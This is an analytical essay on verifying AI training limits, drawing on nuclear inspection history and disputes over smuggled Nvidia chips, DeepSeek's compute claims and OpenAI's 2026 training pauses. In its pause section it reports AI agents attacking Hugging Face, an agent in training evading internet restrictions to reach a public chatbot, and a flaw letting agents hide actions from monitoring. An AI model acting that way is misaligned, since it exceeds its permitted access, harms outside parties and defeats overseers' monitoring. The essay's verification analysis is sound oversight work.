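For routine questions, Baker and colleagues point to the permanent consultative commissions set up by some arms control treaties, where experts from both sides meet to clear up ambiguities. Such a commission needs few resources and would probably resolve most false alarms from a power meter.

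The pause is the option best suited to AI, because it doesn't require anyone to decide who is guilty before the run finishes. It is worth ordering if:

chance of a violation × harm that the pause prevents > cost of the pause

At $2 per chip-hour, a rate Baker and colleagues use in another calculation, idling 100,000 chips for ten days costs $48 million. If finishing a banned run would do $1 billion of harm, the pause is worthwhile when the chance of a violation is above 4.8%. The harm could easily be much greater, in which case even a weak tip would justify a pause.

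But a rival could abuse such a generous rule by sending in a false whistleblower every few months, and each pause would cost an innocent company $4.8 million a day. The agreement might limit how often a party can trigger a pause and make it pay compensation if its tips are repeatedly false. A pause also wouldn't stop a run at a site that nobody has found.

Baker and colleagues include partial penalties to deter a violator from building up a serious violation out of several ambiguous ones. If four unrelated incidents each have a 30% chance of being a violation, there is only a 24% chance that all four are innocent. If penalties required proof of a single incident, the violator could escape punishment. This calculation holds only if the incidents are unrelated, so four false alarms from the same faulty meter should count as one.

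The main warning comes from North Korea's reaction in 1993. The IAEA board escalated correctly on strong evidence, and North Korea responded by announcing its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An inspectorate cannot force a party to cooperate, so governments need to decide in advance what they will do if one refuses.

### Famous cases don't give a success rate

We can't work out how often combining informants and sensors succeeds by counting these cases, because they leave out every violation that nobody discovered. The same is true of the leaked secrets and detected frauds discussed earlier.

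Baker reports that the strongest widely used verification system in each of three kinds of nuclear treaty has had no known major failures, and that these systems detected the few known attempts at serious violations. This record is encouraging, but it leaves out any violations that went undetected. Baker also notes that the IAEA's earlier system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. The record may also be biased the other way, because governments may settle false suspicions quietly. The Kumchang-ri case, for example, is well known partly because it leaked.

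The cases are better evidence of how things go wrong. One is enough to prove that analysts can explain away a wall.

### How well the comparison carries over to AI

Baker thinks that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable problems of verifying AI rules through chips would be no harder than those states managed in nuclear arms control. That preparation includes developing ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets and setting up an initial verification system that states could expand quickly. He points out that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they allowed inspections of long-range ones.

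This argument is decent on cost and secrecy, the problems it mostly addresses, but detection looks harder. The IAEA could date North Korea's plutonium years after the event and find uranium at al-Kibar after Syria had cleared the site. A training run leaves no radioactive trace, and a utility's records wouldn't show what the electricity was for.

A data center can also switch within hours from serving customers to training a banned model, so an insider's photograph of a server hall or an inspector's report would quickly go out of date. Human and technical evidence about an AI project therefore has to cover the same days, which none of these cases required so strictly. Syria, for example, needed years to build its reactor, so a photograph from one year could still help analysts interpret a satellite image from the next.

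Allison and Herzog describe nuclear detection as improving in jumps, each following a crisis such as the discovery of Iraq's program. With AI, there may not be time to learn from several such crises.

Some parts of AI verification may be easier than nuclear verification. Allison and Herzog note that the last steps of building a nuclear weapon can take place in small laboratories, which are hard to observe. A frontier training run still needs many chips and a lot of power, and only a few companies can make the chips.

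Verification is harder when many private companies are involved. One data center may involve a landlord, a cloud company and an AI developer, each with its own secrets and lawyers, and each able to say that another was responsible. In the United States, even chemical weapons inspectors may need a warrant to enter a private site if the owner objects. But companies can also make verification easier, because they keep records that a government can't easily control, especially when the companies are foreign. Kamel told the inspectors that one Iraqi factory had nothing to do with centrifuges, but the IAEA official already knew this was false because the German company building it had admitted its purpose.

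## AI cases in which insider and technical evidence met

No inspectorate has yet caught anyone breaking a limit on AI training, so the closest AI parallels to al-Kibar are public disputes in which reporters, officials or companies made claims about chips and training runs and other people tried to check them. These disputes are less settled than the weapons cases because no official inquiry has established who was right.

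### 115,000 chips for the desert

In 2025, Bloomberg reporters examined investment approvals, tender documents and company filings for data centers in western China. Their article *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips* reports that Chinese firms planned to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in about three dozen of these data centers. According to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*, the firms wanted H100s and H200s, which nobody in China could legally buy without a US license. About 80,500 of the chips were planned for a single state-owned compound in Yiwu County, Xinjiang. That many H100s could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about five weeks at 40% utilization.

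The plans were detailed. For example, the energy company Nyocor intended to install 625 servers with eight H100s each, starting with 250. The Decoder reports that it would lease them to Infinigence AI. This level of detail makes it likely that at least some of the firms were serious, but none of the documents explained how anyone would get the chips. Local officials were also offering investors a 20% discount on electricity, so firms had a reason to promise impressive hardware even if they couldn't get it.

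An investment approval only shows what a firm wants to do. A tender is somewhat stronger evidence, since the buyer is asking suppliers to deliver by a certain date. LexisNexis describes a July tender from a county-owned firm in Jiangsu province for 48 servers with 384 H200s, due by the end of the year. But a tender may not attract a supplier. To show that the chips had arrived, the reporters would have needed something like a delivery record or a witness who had seen the servers.

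Bloomberg reported that construction in Yiwu was going ahead, which is good evidence that the project was real. But a data center for Huawei chips would need the same foundations, and the reporters couldn't find out what was going inside. They asked eight operators for interviews, and each one ignored them, refused, or agreed and then cancelled.

Counting a compound's cooling equipment, as Epoch AI does, could show whether it has enough cooling to run all 80,500 H100s, which would need about 105 MW of IT power. A finished compound with cooling for 20 MW, for example, could not. Cooling for 105 MW wouldn't show that the H100s were there, because the compound could instead be full of Huawei chips or nearly empty.

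The Chinese government said that one data center already built in Xinjiang had 24,000 petaflops of computing power (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second). Tom's Hardware equates this with about 12,000 H100s, a conversion that assumes 8-bit arithmetic. If the officials meant 16-bit arithmetic, the figure would equal 24,000 H100s. The site could also reach 24,000 petaflops of 8-bit arithmetic with about 81,000 H20s, a much slower chip that Nvidia designed for sale in China. The official figure is therefore not evidence that the site had any banned chips.

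Bloomberg's sources familiar with US investigations were skeptical of the whole plan. They all believed that China had some banned chips, but none knew of a smuggling network that could get more than 100,000 and send them to one place. Two senior Biden administration officials thought China had about 25,000. One of them didn't find this number terribly concerning, according to the report as quoted in *China's ambitious AI push faces supply roadblock in Nvidia chip haul*.

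Their doubts deserve less weight than their positions suggest. None of the people familiar with the investigations had known about the building program in Xinjiang, so they might not have noticed its suppliers either. The estimate of 25,000 also looks much too low in hindsight, since Epoch AI's range for smuggling up to the end of 2025 starts at 290,000 H100-equivalents. Much of that smuggling may have happened after the officials gave their estimate, but probably not the nine-tenths needed to explain the gap.

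Nvidia told Bloomberg that building a working AI data center from unofficial or used parts was risky and impractical. It has repeatedly said there is no sign of large-scale diversion of its chips to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the US Commerce Department, told lawmakers that smuggling was happening. Nvidia and Kessler can both be right only if the smuggling was small, which is hard to believe if the later allegations about $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers are even roughly correct. The companies in the filings declined to comment.

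C4ADS (2026), the nonprofit that had also searched customs records for chips, studied Xinjiang government documents from 2024 and 2025 and found references to American and Taiwanese technology across the region's data center projects. This supports Bloomberg's finding that buyers there ask for American hardware. The check is only partial because the documents, like Bloomberg's evidence, show which chips buyers specified, not whether they received them. In one of C4ADS's two main cases, a contract for a vocational school, the chips weren't powerful enough for export controls to cover them.

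Bloomberg said it had found no evidence that China had amassed 115,000 banned chips, or that smaller numbers had gone to centralized sites. Its investigation therefore established that firms had plans for 115,000 chips, but not how many, if any, they installed.

It may also have become harder to tell whether any chips in Yiwu are illegal. In December 2025 President Trump decided to let Chinese firms buy H200s, although shipments were still stalled in February, according to Deccan Herald's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. An inspector who found H200s in Yiwu would need to know when they arrived and who sold them.

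### DeepSeek's costs

The Chinese company DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 for training strong AI models at an apparently very low cost. In its technical report on DeepSeek-V3, the company estimated the training cost at $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China until late 2023.

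Outsiders can check part of this claim. DeepSeek published the model, so anyone can confirm that it uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token. The company says it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the earlier formula gives:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

DeepSeek says pretraining took 2.664 million of the chip-hours. Each chip would then have averaged 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, or 34% of an H800's peak in 16-bit arithmetic. That is believable and close to the figure for Meta's largest Llama 3 model. If the run had really cost ten times as much, DeepSeek would have needed to train on ten times as much text or waste most of its chips' time.

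This is decent evidence for the amount of computing, but the token count still comes from the company itself. The arithmetic also can't show which chips DeepSeek used. An H800 is as fast as an H100 at these calculations, so the totals would be the same if DeepSeek had used smuggled H100s.

Much of the argument about cost was about what the $5.576 million covered. DeepSeek's report said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure was also based on the price of renting chips rather than buying them. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on chips. Both figures could be right, because V3 used only 2,048 chips for about two months.

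The same problem came up in September 2025, when DeepSeek published a paper in *Nature* on its R1 model. The paper reported a cost of $294,000, which covers only the extra training that turned V3 into R1. The journal's reviewers could question the method but had no way to count the chips.

The best-known estimate of DeepSeek's hardware is about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, and several people who repeated it may have had the same source. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, posted the number online in November 2024. Two months later Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said on television that he understood DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. He may have had his own source or been repeating Patel's post. SemiAnalysis then published an estimate that included 30,000 H20s, 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s.

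Tom's Hardware later gave this breakdown as the cluster DeepSeek had used to train R1, without naming a source. This turned an estimate of the chips the company had access to into a claim about a single training run. Even if the estimate was correct, only the 10,000 H100s would have broken the export rules, because Nvidia could legally sell H800s and H20s to China for part of that period.

An unnamed US official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had access to large volumes of H100s. Nvidia replied that, according to its review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. These statements don't strictly contradict each other, since the official was describing access and Nvidia use.

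### The Blackwell accusation

The later accusation is about a different model, DeepSeek-V4, and a newer chip, Nvidia's Blackwell. In December 2025 the news site The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Blackwells. According to Bloomberg's summary, *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the alleged smugglers first installed the chips in data centers in countries that allowed their sale, waited for companies that develop server equipment to inspect them, then took the servers apart and shipped them to China. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* adds that they used eight-chip servers because those are easier to transport. If this is accurate, an auditor who visited only once, before the servers were taken apart, would have found no chips missing.

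In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips. The official thought the chips were probably in the company's data center in Inner Mongolia, but declined to say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained them, according to the report carried by Arab News.

It is unclear whether the official's statement is independent of The Information's report. The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release* points out that rumors of smuggling had circulated since late 2025. The statement added a lot of evidence if the government had intercepted messages or recruited someone at the data center, but very little if the official had read the December story or talked to the same people as its reporters.

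The official also said that the United States expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of American chips before releasing the model. This could well be true, but it makes the accusation harder to test, because if outside researchers find no such signs, people who believe the official can say that DeepSeek removed them.

DeepSeek's behavior before the release doesn't help much either. According to *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing*, the company gave an early version of V4 to Huawei but not to Nvidia or AMD. A company hiding its Blackwells might do this, but so might one that wanted its model to run well on Chinese chips.

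Nvidia said in December that it had no evidence of the "phantom data centers" in The Information's story, and that it follows up reports of smuggling. In February it declined to comment, and DeepSeek didn't respond. Nvidia has a commercial interest here, since confirmed smuggling could lead to stricter export rules. Its denial also doesn't rule out smuggling, which could occur without Nvidia having evidence of it.

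None of the public evidence for the Blackwell accusation is technical. Satellite images of the Inner Mongolia site could show how much power it might use, but at Huawei's campus in the same region, Epoch AI still had to guess the chip type. A photograph of a chip's serial number would be more useful, because Nvidia or the server maker might be able to trace the original buyer from it. But someone might have swapped the label, as prosecutors say happened in the Supermicro case. Nvidia is reportedly developing a feature that tracks where its newer chips are, but it would help only on chips with it turned on.

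Even if the accusation is true, it doesn't show that DeepSeek lied about V3. The company finished that model in 2024, before Blackwells were widely available, so it could have trained V3 on legal chips and V4 on smuggled ones.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company said it had stopped some of its training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's post from 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the time of the post, while smaller-scale training continued. Other research and work on products for customers also continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI didn't say that it had paused pretraining.

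A broader pause followed in September, after an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). OpenAI said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. The phrase "with tool-use" could apply to all three activities or only to inference. If it applies to all three, pretraining could have continued, since a model in pretraining only predicts text and doesn't use tools.

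| What OpenAI paused | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models running code or using internet tools in research clusters | Immediately after the Hugging Face incident | Different dates for different jobs |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | No exact date given | After two weeks |
| Largest planned reinforcement learning run | No exact date given | 28 August |
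| Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | 20 or 25 September | 1 October |

Nearly all of these dates come from OpenAI, and some are unclear. The company didn't answer when reporters asked when the summer slowdown had begun and would end, according to a Guardian report quoted in NEXTA's *OpenAI slows down training after its AI carried out hack*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company "restarted" the large run on 28 August, but the earlier post had called it a planned run, so it may never have started, in which case outsiders could not have seen it stop.

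The start of the September pause is uncertain too. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which implies a start on 20 September. But Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, a Norwegian news report, places the decision a few hours after OpenAI made other disclosures on Friday 25 September. OpenAI may have stopped one run on the 20th and the rest on the 25th, in which case the rest were paused for six days.

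OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, anyone relying on the company's public statements would have thought the pause was still in force. Three weeks is most of the 29 days that a 10²⁶ FLOP run takes at our 100,000-chip site.

Anthropic first took a different position, saying in mid-August that its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August it said it had paused some higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. These statements are compatible, because a company can stop using some training environments and keep training the model in others. No one outside Anthropic appears to have confirmed its pause either, and it isn't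 clear exactly when the work resumed.

### Could anyone have checked the pauses?

Power data might have helped in the simplest case. OpenAI said it had used more than 100,000 AI chips at its Stargate data centers for Astra's training run, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Even if each chip needed only as much power as an H100, together they would draw 130 MW. Leaving them idle for two weeks would cut electricity use by about 44 gigawatt-hours, a drop that would be obvious in a utility's ordinary records.

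OpenAI never claimed that its chips were idle. A company with other work to do would presumably use them for smaller experiments or for customers, and power use could stay about the same. It would also have been hard to confirm a pause with fast power meters, because much of reinforcement learning is inference. If pretraining continued, the meters would have detected its regular power swings even during a real pause.

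Staff could have provided better evidence, since an engineer who schedules jobs on OpenAI's clusters would know which runs had stopped and on what day. But the public statements from inside the company came from its leaders. Forkast quotes Mia Glaese, who leads safety and alignment at OpenAI, as saying in August that "we are very far from everything running back to normal." This is a little more convincing than a press release because she admitted that the disruption was continuing, but she was still speaking for the company whose claim needed checking.

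The closest thing to outside confirmation seems to have come from the White House. In early August, an official said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay Astra's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This confirms that OpenAI told the government the same thing it told the public, but not that any training stopped, since a company can delay a release while training continues at full speed.

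Outside evaluators already had some access to OpenAI, but for other purposes. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta let METR examine their most capable internal models. In their pilot review, METR and Redwood Research also looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. On 22 October they reported several, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators said they had not verified the fixes.

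This let readers distinguish the repairs that OpenAI claimed from those that somebody had checked. The evaluators apparently didn't check the dates of the pauses. Checking them would probably be easier than finding security flaws, as long as the evaluators could see the job records for all of the company's clusters, including rented ones.

Nobody seems to have publicly denied that the pauses happened. OpenAI had reasons to exaggerate them, because it faced criticism over the Hugging Face attack and was preparing to sell shares to the public. But delays are expensive, and hundreds of employees might have noticed a false claim. The pauses probably happened roughly as OpenAI described them, though this conclusion rests on the company's incentives, not on verification.

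OpenAI also says the main pauses have ended. On 1 September the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, and it is unclear when those restarted.

### When a second source could have disagreed

A second source was most useful in these cases when it could have contradicted the first. Bloomberg asked people familiar with smuggling investigations, who might have known of a network big enough to supply Yiwu. They knew of none, and the reporters had no delivery records, so Bloomberg could report only that 115,000 chips were planned. DeepSeek's published model could also have contradicted the company's report. If V3 had used 370 billion parameters per token, the chip-hours it reported would have been too few for the training run, even with H800s running at peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

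The White House official, by contrast, would have said the same thing about OpenAI whether or not its training had stopped. C4ADS's documents would probably look much the same whether Yiwu had 80,500 banned chips or none. The official's accusation against DeepSeek is harder to assess, because nobody outside the government knows whether it came from separate intelligence.

METR and Redwood were the obvious choices to verify OpenAI's September pause because they had already worked with the company's internal systems. They could have checked the job records from 20 September to 1 October to see whether the runs had stopped.
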